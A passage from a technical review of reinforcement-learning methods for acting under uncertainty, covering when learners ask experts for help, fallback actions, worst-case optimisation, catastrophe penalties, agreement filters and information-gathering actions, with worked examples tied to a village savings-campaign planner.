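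*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates danger separately from disagreement. It trains several policies on different resamples of the demonstrations, and the robot asks for help if they disagree about the action or if a learned Q-function predicts a low chance of completing the task. The user chooses how often the robot may ask, such as in 1% of steps. The program then sets one threshold for disagreement and one for danger, each so that 1% of the states visited so far lie above it.

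In simulation, the robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Hoque and colleagues trained it with each signal alone and with both, then tested it with and without help.

| Reason for asking | Successes without help | Successes with help |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Predicted failure only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Either | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Disagreement among the policies identified most of the states where the robot needed help, but adding a direct estimate of failure produced a better policy. A robot can have little room for error even in a familiar position where all its policies agree. Each signal has its own threshold, so together they can trigger requests about twice as often as the user intended. With a target of 1%, disagreement triggered requests in 1.15% of steps, and predicted failure triggered them in 0.79%.

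Each interruption takes up the person's time in switching tasks as well as in intervening. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as the number of handovers multiplied by the sum of the switching time and the average length of an intervention. If switching takes 10 steps, five one-step interventions take 5 × (10 + 1) = 55 steps, while one five-step intervention takes 15. Their robot therefore has to meet a stricter standard to take back control than to keep it. In a study with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with this method and 5.1 with the next best one.

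*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) asked the expert only about the visited states where its ensemble disagreed most. The ensemble was a single network with different parts switched off at random. On a simulated running task, this method asked about only 10% of the states and matched a learner that asked about all of them. On a racing task where it could ask about 20% of the states, all training runs succeeded, compared with 40% when the states were chosen at random. But the learner was sometimes confident in its mistakes, so it never asked about them and kept repeating them.

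More recent work has moved away from fixed disagreement thresholds, although the October 2026 survey *Physical AI* (2026) still uses Hoque and colleagues' method as its example of robots that request help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives two examples of such thresholds failing in a driving simulator. When the car in front turned suddenly, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the learner did not ask for help. On a curve that a trained learner could already handle, disagreement exceeded the threshold and the learner asked unnecessarily.

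Cai and colleagues instead trained a Q-function to predict when an expert would intervene. The training target is +1 where the learner's action differs clearly from the expert's and −1 for the expert's own actions. The function also learns from later steps, so its value can rise before a mistake. After 2,000 steps of expert help, the resulting policy completed 82% of the test drives, compared with 60% for Menda and colleagues' method and 58% for Hoque and colleagues'. When the function did not learn from later steps, the policy completed 57%, so most of the advantage over disagreement seems to depend on anticipating mistakes. Cai and colleagues used a trained program as the expert and did not test the method with people.

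*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adjusts its thresholds to recent levels of uncertainty, because those levels are unknown in advance and change during training. Once the learner asks, it follows the expert for several steps. An adaptive threshold keeps the number of questions manageable, but if every state became riskier, a threshold at the top 5% of recent scores would still send only about 5% of decisions to the expert. Expected regret has a fixed unit, so a planner can instead set a fixed threshold on it and ask more often when more is at stake.

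These learners need an expert's answers during training, which a planner with a fixed record lacks. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for a setting closer to the planner's, in which programs train without an expert and must decide, once deployed, when to ask one.

### Guarantees for learners that ask

No learner can avoid irreparable mistakes without some help or prior knowledge. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that tries one to find out which is which may be stuck with low reward. Asking for help isn't enough on its own either. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved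 that, in general, a learner either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

Guarantees become possible if the learner can apply an answer to similar states. Under this and other standard assumptions, the 2025 paper proves that both the average regret and how often the learner asks go to zero over time. But when the state has n numbers, the bound on total regret over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). A Q-Ising state with four groups has eight numbers, so halving the bound on average regret would take about 262,000 times as many steps.

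The guarantee by Cohen and colleagues is closer to a vote among posterior draws. Their learner imitates a demonstrator and keeps a posterior over models of what the demonstrator would do. In each period, it takes four steps:

1. Rank the models by posterior probability.
2. Keep each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
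4. Use the probability left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models remain. One gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The lowest probabilities for each action are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.8, so the learner asks a person the remaining 20% of the time. If one model were certain of A and the other certain of B, the learner would always ask.

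A model with a posterior probability of 5% gets about one vote in a majority vote among 20 policies, but in this method it can block an action by itself. The learner takes an action only if every remaining model gives the demonstrator some chance of taking it, which protects against rare disasters without an estimate of how bad they would be. However, the learner also hands the decision to a person when the models disagree about actions that are equally good.

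Cohen and colleagues proved that the learner asks less and less often and that its choices approach the demonstrator's. They also proved that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the learner in charge. The proofs don't require the environment to restart or the learner to begin with data. The results hold if the true demonstrator always remains among the models the learner keeps, which happens with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the demonstrator's prior probability.

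The bounds are far too loose for practical use. They limit the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities to

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

With three actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true demonstrator stays in the set with at least 99% probability. But the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁵, so a learner could ask in every period for that many periods without exceeding it.

The learner performed much better in a small simulation, where it chose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. The clients would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The learner began with about half a million possible demonstrators. Over 20 runs of 32,768 periods each, it made an average of 487 queries per run, and no client left.

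The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator is available whenever the learner defers, and that the analyst sets α well below w, which requires estimating the prior probability of an unknown demonstrator. The result about unlikely events also assumes that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether the learner or the demonstrator chose an action. The guarantee only compares the learner with the demonstrator, so a learner that copies a reckless demonstrator can be equally reckless.

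Above all, the true demonstrator has to be among the models, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings. Suppose half of all months have a harvest, and an adviser visits B after a harvest and A otherwise. If every model leaves out the harvest, the most probable ones will eventually all assign a 50% probability to the adviser visiting B in any month. The probability left over for asking then goes to zero, and the learner visits B half the time, whether or not there has been a harvest.

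## How can a policy act cautiously without a person to ask?

A policy that can't hand a decision to a person has four main ways to act cautiously. It can switch to a preset safe action, choose the action that does best under the least favourable draws, reject actions whose value estimates disagree, or act to gather information. The first two have reduced crashes in simulators, although none of those experiments used votes among policies trained on posterior draws. The first three steer a planner away from uncertain actions, so the planner may never learn whether those actions are good.

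### Fallback actions

A *fallback action* is a preset safe action that replaces the policy's choice when uncertainty passes a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) describes one for a simulated car that had to cross an intersection with up to four other vehicles. The car could go ahead, give way or follow one of the other vehicles. Its reward was 1 for crossing and −1 for a collision, with a small penalty for jerky driving.

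Ten Q-networks learned from different resamples of the car's experience. Each network's output was the sum of a trainable part and a fixed random part. In common situations, training cancels the random part and the networks agree. In situations that were rare or absent in training, the random parts remain and the Q-values differ.

For each action, Hoel and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the ten Q-values by their mean. On familiar test drives, this ratio averaged about 0.04 for the chosen action and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so they set a limit of 0.2 on the ratio. The car took the action with the highest average Q-value among those below the limit. If none was, the car gave way, braking at up to 10 metres per second squared, twice the usual maximum.

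In 100 test drives like those in training, the limit removed all collisions. Hoel and colleagues then had the other vehicles drive at up to 20 metres per second, whereas their target speeds in training had never exceeded 12. Without the limit, the car sometimes collided after pulling out in front of a vehicle approaching faster than any it had met in training. The limit prevented most of these collisions, and the car used the fallback more often as the other vehicles got faster.

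The fixed random parts may explain why disagreement was a useful warning in unfamiliar conditions here and a poor one in the world-model experiments, but Hoel and colleagues did not test an ensemble without them. They plot the collision rates without giving exact figures, and they don't report how much time the extra braking added. A car could avoid every collision by never entering the intersection, so the collision rate alone doesn't show whether the fallback was worth using.

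Dividing the standard deviation by the mean also inflates the ratio when the mean Q-value is close to zero. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives a ratio of 0.1 if the mean is 0.5, but 1 if the mean is 0.05. A negative mean gives a negative ratio, which is below any positive limit. Unless the program ignores the sign, an action that all ten networks predict will end in a crash could pass.

### When doing nothing does harm

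Braking is a reasonable fallback for a car that has not yet entered an intersection, but a savings campaign has no obvious equivalent. The planner could skip a month whenever the policies' votes are widely split, but in the village simulations adoption never starts without a treatment, so a planner who never acts ends with no adopters.

Skipping a visit later in the campaign can also lose more adopters than choosing the wrong community. In a village community with the 90% dropout rate, treating a household whose ten neighbours all lack the product brings in about five of them, so skipping the visit immediately loses six adopters. One in ten of those would have stayed and brought in five more each, so the loss is 3.6 adopters in the next period and 2.2 in the one after. With the study's discount factor of 0.8, the total loss is equivalent to about 12 adopters for one period. By comparison,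 when the draws split evenly between two communities whose Q-values differ by only 0.01 under every draw, picking either one loses on average the equivalent of at most about one adopter for one period.

A better fallback would keep the campaign going with a simple rule, such as treating the best-connected untreated household in each community in turn. In the village tests by Nar and colleagues, that rule produced about two fewer adopters per village, on average, than Q-Ising. The planner would take roughly that loss while false alarms kept the fallback in use. But a simple rule can also be a bad fallback, since most rules based on the network map did worse on the synthetic network than choosing a group at random.

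### Choosing for the worst draws

The planner can compare how each action does when the uncertain quantities turn out badly, so it doesn't need to name a safe action in advance. *k-of-N optimisation* samples N draws, keeps the k draws under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy's average result under those k.

Suppose three actions have the following values under five draws.

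| Action | Values under the five draws | Average of all 5 | Average of the worst 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, −20 | 4 | −5 | −20 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 3, 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A 5-of-5 rule, which is ordinary averaging, picks A. A 2-of-5 rule picks B, and a 1-of-5 rule picks C. A majority vote picks A by four to one.

The best policy under such a rule may choose at random. If A is worth 10 under half the draws and 0 under the rest, and B is the reverse, either action alone could yield 0, but tossing a coin between them yields 5 on average under every draw. To find such mixtures, the program computes in each round how much better each action would have done than the current policy, averaged over the k worst draws. It adds up these differences over the rounds, then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting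 negative totals as zero.

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested whether this method finds cautious actions that nobody has labelled as cautious. They trained networks with different random seeds and data orders to predict the rewards for naming handwritten digits. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned nothing. An eleventh action, which they describe as asking for help, always earned 0.25. The program saw the actions only as a numbered list.

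They then showed the program pictures of clothes and letters. A policy that relied on a single network chose the eleventh action for less than 2% of the clothes. A 1-of-20 policy computed separately for each picture chose it for 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. Most of the letters for which it chose another action looked like digits, such as o and s. On familiar digits, every policy was still at least 96.9% accurate, and the 1-of-20 policy chose the eleventh action less than 2% of the time.

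When the program looked for the worst draws for a whole collection of pictures at once, it was much less cautious and chose the eleventh action for at most 29% of the clothes and 6% of the letters. A draw that is bad for the collection may be harmless for a particular picture. A planner can likewise look for the worst draws for the whole campaign or for each month. The monthly version is more cautious, but it assumes the truth could change every month to whatever would do the most harm.

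In other tests, the cautious action depended on the circumstances. In one, naming the digit 9 earned 10 if correct and lost 1.22 if wrong, while naming 0 earned 1 or lost 0.22. When shown clothes instead of digits, the more robust policies named lower digits. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then added a help action that earned 0.05 when a signal showed that help was available, but lost 1.22 when it wasn't. The robust policies often used it when help was available, but never when it wasn't, naming low digits instead.

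The program also needed enough data to learn which option was safe. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the training pictures, making the policy more robust didn't make it more cautious, because the networks had not learned that the help action gave a reliable reward. With 10% of the pictures, the robust policies were cautious again. A worst-case rule might therefore add little useful caution when a planner has a very short record.

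The last test was a simple driving game in which all the obstacles had been beside the road during training. When obstacles appeared on the road, the robust policies drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed. The robust policies also covered less distance, so they earned less of the reward the game gave for each step forward.

The method's guarantee covers uncertainty about rewards but not about how actions change the state. It therefore doesn't cover the network study, where the draws differ in how adoption spreads. Mohammedalamen and colleagues write that a sound method for this kind of uncertainty would seem to need policies that depend on the full history, which makes them much more complex. Their program also has to evaluate each policy exactly and store a separate entry for each state, so it would need approximations to handle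 a village.

A single failed training run can distort a worst-case rule even more than an average, so the analyst should check extreme values by retraining before using them.

A simpler way to use the worst draws is to choose among finished policies. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2026) call their version Exploitation vs Caution in *An offline risk-aware policy selection method for Bayesian Markov decision processes*. The analyst supplies a fixed set of candidate policies, and the program selects the one with the best risk-aware score over the posterior. Suppose one policy earns 2.0 under 18 of 20 draws and 0.2 under the other two, while another earns 1.6 under all of them. The first has the higher average, 1.82, but the second does better in the worst 10% of draws.

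Angelotti and colleagues report that the method selected robust policies in several simple environments. For Q-Ising, the candidates could be the 20 per-draw policies and a few simple rules. Testing the 20 policies under all 20 draws takes 400 evaluations, each with many simulated campaigns. The selected policy can't be better than the best candidate, and errors shared by all the simulators would affect every score.

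### Counting predictions of catastrophe

If the planner can say in advance what would count as a disaster, the models can vote on whether it will happen instead of on which action is best. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, score a plan by

predicted reward − λ × Σ (share of models that predict a catastrophe)

The sum runs over the steps of the plan, and λ is the weight of the penalty. A model counts as predicting a catastrophe if the catastrophe probability it predicts is above a chosen limit. Zhang and colleagues treat their models as a bootstrap ensemble.

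Suppose a fast turn has a predicted reward of 100 and takes three steps. None of five models predicts a crash at the first step, one does at the second, and two do at the third, so the shares of models predicting a crash add up to 0.6. A slow turn has a predicted reward of 80 and no predicted crashes. With λ = 10, the fast turn scores 100 − 10 × 0.6 = 94, and the planner takes it. With λ = 50, the fast turn scores 70, and the planner takes the slow turn. Disagreement about two equally safe routes would not affect either score.

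Zhang and colleagues trained their planner on simulated cars between 0.05 and 0.10 wide, then gave it a car 0.20 wide and ten attempts to turn a corner without touching the edge of the road. Only their planner could complete the turn. In a similar test with a car 0.15 wide, it drove more slowly and swung wider than the same planner without the penalty. In familiar conditions, it scored slightly lower than other methods at both driving and balancing a pole. When it was trained on poles shorter than 0.8 and tested on poles at least 1.5 long, its caution delayed the fall but rarely prevented it.

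They also tried a version that ignored catastrophes and maximised the average of the worst half of the predicted rewards. It scored about 750 on a running robot with a disabled front foot, compared with about 1,400 for the catastrophe penalty and 1,200 for a planner with no special caution. In this task, general pessimism about rewards was worse than no special caution, while a penalty for a specific danger helped.

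The penalty needs examples of catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues could collect these in simulators, where crashes did no harm, but a campaign record may not contain any communities where adoption collapsed. Their planner also kept learning during its attempts in the new conditions, so their results don't show how well a fixed policy would do.

### Keeping only actions on which estimates agree

An *agreement filter* removes actions whose value estimates differ too much, then picks the best remaining action. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applies one to patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the program recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

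Giving neither fluid nor vasopressors isn't automatically the cautious choice, because it avoids their risks but also gives up their benefits. Fluid may restore blood flow to the organs but can also build up in the body, and vasopressors support blood pressure but have their own risks.

The program chooses a treatment in four steps.

1. A language model that has learned to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments, some of which may be the same.
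2. Three neural networks estimate the value of each treatment. Each network has two outputs for this value. The program averages each output over the three networks and measures the gap between the two averages.
3. The program removes proposals whose gap exceeds a cutoff, which Pei and colleagues set so that 75% of the recorded decisions in a validation set would pass.
4. It picks the remaining treatment with the highest value, using the lower of the two averages.

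Suppose the cutoff is 0.10 and three proposals have values of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, with gaps of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. The filter removes the first, and the program picks the second. If the gaps were 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, none would pass. The program would then restore all three and pick the first, which has the highest value but also the largest gap. The filter has no effect in states where every estimate is doubtful, so Pei and colleagues describe it as a preference, not a safety constraint. A more cautious fallback would be the clinicians' usual treatment, as in the method of Sonabend-W and colleagues.

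Pei and colleagues estimated the policy's value from the records of 500 patients left out of training. Survival counts as 1 and death as −1, and discounting shrinks both towards zero. The first estimate in the table combines a model's predictions with a correction based on the recorded treatments and outcomes, and the second uses the predictions alone.

| Policy | Corrected estimate (95% interval) | Predictions alone |
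|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 |
| Program without the filter | 1.022 (0.821 to 1.195) | 0.678 |
| Program with the filter | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 |

Without the filter, the corrected estimate is above 1, the highest value a policy can have. The filter brought that estimate into the possible range and nearly halved the width of its interval, but hardly changed the estimate from predictions alone. It made the policy easier to evaluate, but there is little sign that it improved the treatments. At a second hospital, the filtered program's estimated gain over clinicians was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

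The gap between the two outputs also measures only a narrow kind of uncertainty. Both outputs learn from the same data and targets and differ only in their random starting values, so the gap mostly reflects the randomness of initialization. A filter for policies trained on posterior draws could instead use how much each action's Q-value lead over the alternatives varies across the draws. The lead is a better measure than the Q-value itself because a draw that raises or lowers all the Q-values equally doesn't change which action is best.

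### Acting to learn

Sometimes the best response to uncertainty is an action whose only benefit is information. Spaan describes a maze from a 1995 paper by Parr and Russell in which a robot starts in one of two rooms that look the same. Action b leads to a reward of 1 in one room and a penalty of 1 in the other, and action c does the reverse. Action a takes the robot to a place that looks different for each room, and repeating it brings the robot back. The robot should take action a twice, note what it sees on the way, and then choose between b and c.

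If each of 20 policies treats the room as known, with ten assuming one room and ten the other, ten vote for b and ten for c. None votes for a, just as no policy voted to inspect the machine in the maintenance example. The table also shows the averaged Q-values, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a task that ends with the reward or penalty. It adds an option to wait one step without learning anything.

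| Action | Q-value in room 1 | Q-value in room 2 | Average | True value to a robot that doesn't know its room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| wait | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Without the option to wait, averaging happens to pick a. If the robot can also wait, waiting has the highest average, because averaging Q-values assumes all uncertainty will be gone after the next action. But waiting doesn't reduce the robot's uncertainty, so it keeps waiting forever.

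Melo and Ribeiro (2005), in *The Use of Transition Entropy in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, propose a remedy for this flaw. Their method computes a second set of Q-values from rewards that count for more when an action leaves less uncertainty. The robot then maximises the average over its possible positions of

H × (second Q-value) + (1 − H) × (ordinary Q-value)

Here H is the entropy of the robot's beliefs about its position, on a scale from 0 to 1, not the entropy of votes. In the paper's tests, this method did no worse than averaging where averaging was nearly optimal, and it was nearly optimal where averaging clearly failed.

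High entropy alone doesn't justify a detour. Melo and Ribeiro note that simpler entropy methods assume the most uncertain situation is also the worst, which need not be true. Finding out which draw is right also has no value if every draw favours the same action. According to Spaan, methods that summarise a robot's beliefs by their mean and entropy are likely to fail when there are several separate possibilities. For example, if a robot is at one end of a corridor and either end is equally likely, its mean position is in the middle.

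Researchers use such shortcuts because exact planning takes so much computation. In *Acting Uncertainty*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996) formulated the optimal solution for robot navigation, found it intractable in general, and compared several heuristics in simulation and on a real robot.

In the savings campaign, information can be worth a short-term loss. Suppose that visits don't influence neighbours, that a visit to A succeeds half the time, and that half the draws put C's success rate at 0.7 and half at 0.2. C's average rate is 0.45, so a planner with one month left should visit A. With more time, the planner can try C once. A success raises C's expected rate to 0.59, so the planner should stay with C, while a failure lowers it to 0.34, so the planner should switch to A. On average, the trial loses 0.05 accounts and each later month gains 0.04. Trying C is therefore better than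 always visiting A if at least three months remain, and over 25 months it gains about 0.9 accounts.

Most of the other methods would choose A every month. Averaging Q-values gives A a lead of 0.05 however long the campaign lasts, because it leaves out the value of learning. A worst-case rule for each decision chooses A because its worst case is 0.5 and C's is 0.2. An agreement filter would probably reject C because the estimates for C differ. A majority vote ties ten to ten, so the planner would try C only by luck.

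A *Bayes-adaptive* policy, as Lin and colleagues define it, takes as input the physical state and the planner's belief, which is the current probability distribution over models. The belief changes with every new observation, so an action can have a high value because of what the planner will learn from it. The calculation for C is a simple example, in which the belief is the probability that C's rate is 0.7.

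The computation needed rises steeply with the length of the plan. With three actions and two possible observations after each, there are 3 plans for a single decision, 27 for two decisions, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Exact methods discard plans that are never the best, but Spaan notes that even this takes a lot of computation. Approximate methods plan only for a sample of the beliefs that the planner is likely to reach.

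Lin and colleagues say that computing exact beliefs about complex models is intractable, and their method doesn't plan actions to gain information. Its main objective draws a new model at every simulated step, so finding out which model applied at one step wouldn't help with the next. They designed it to avoid pessimism, which they think sacrifices the ability to do well outside the recorded data.

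A Q-Ising planner could represent its beliefs as 20 weights, one for each draw. Each month, it would multiply each weight by the probability that draw had assigned to the observed adoption, then rescale the weights to sum to one. The policy would need to take these weights as inputs and be trained on simulated campaigns in which they change. Because the planner would observe hundreds of households, nearly all the weight might soon move to one draw, even if none of the 20 is close to the truth. The benefit would also be small in the village tests, where 500 periods of random treatment had already covered every community.

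An option that needs less computation is to refit the model and retrain the policies each month, which would take about 20 minutes in the network study. The planner would then learn from the visits it made anyway, but it would still never visit C just to see how its residents respond.
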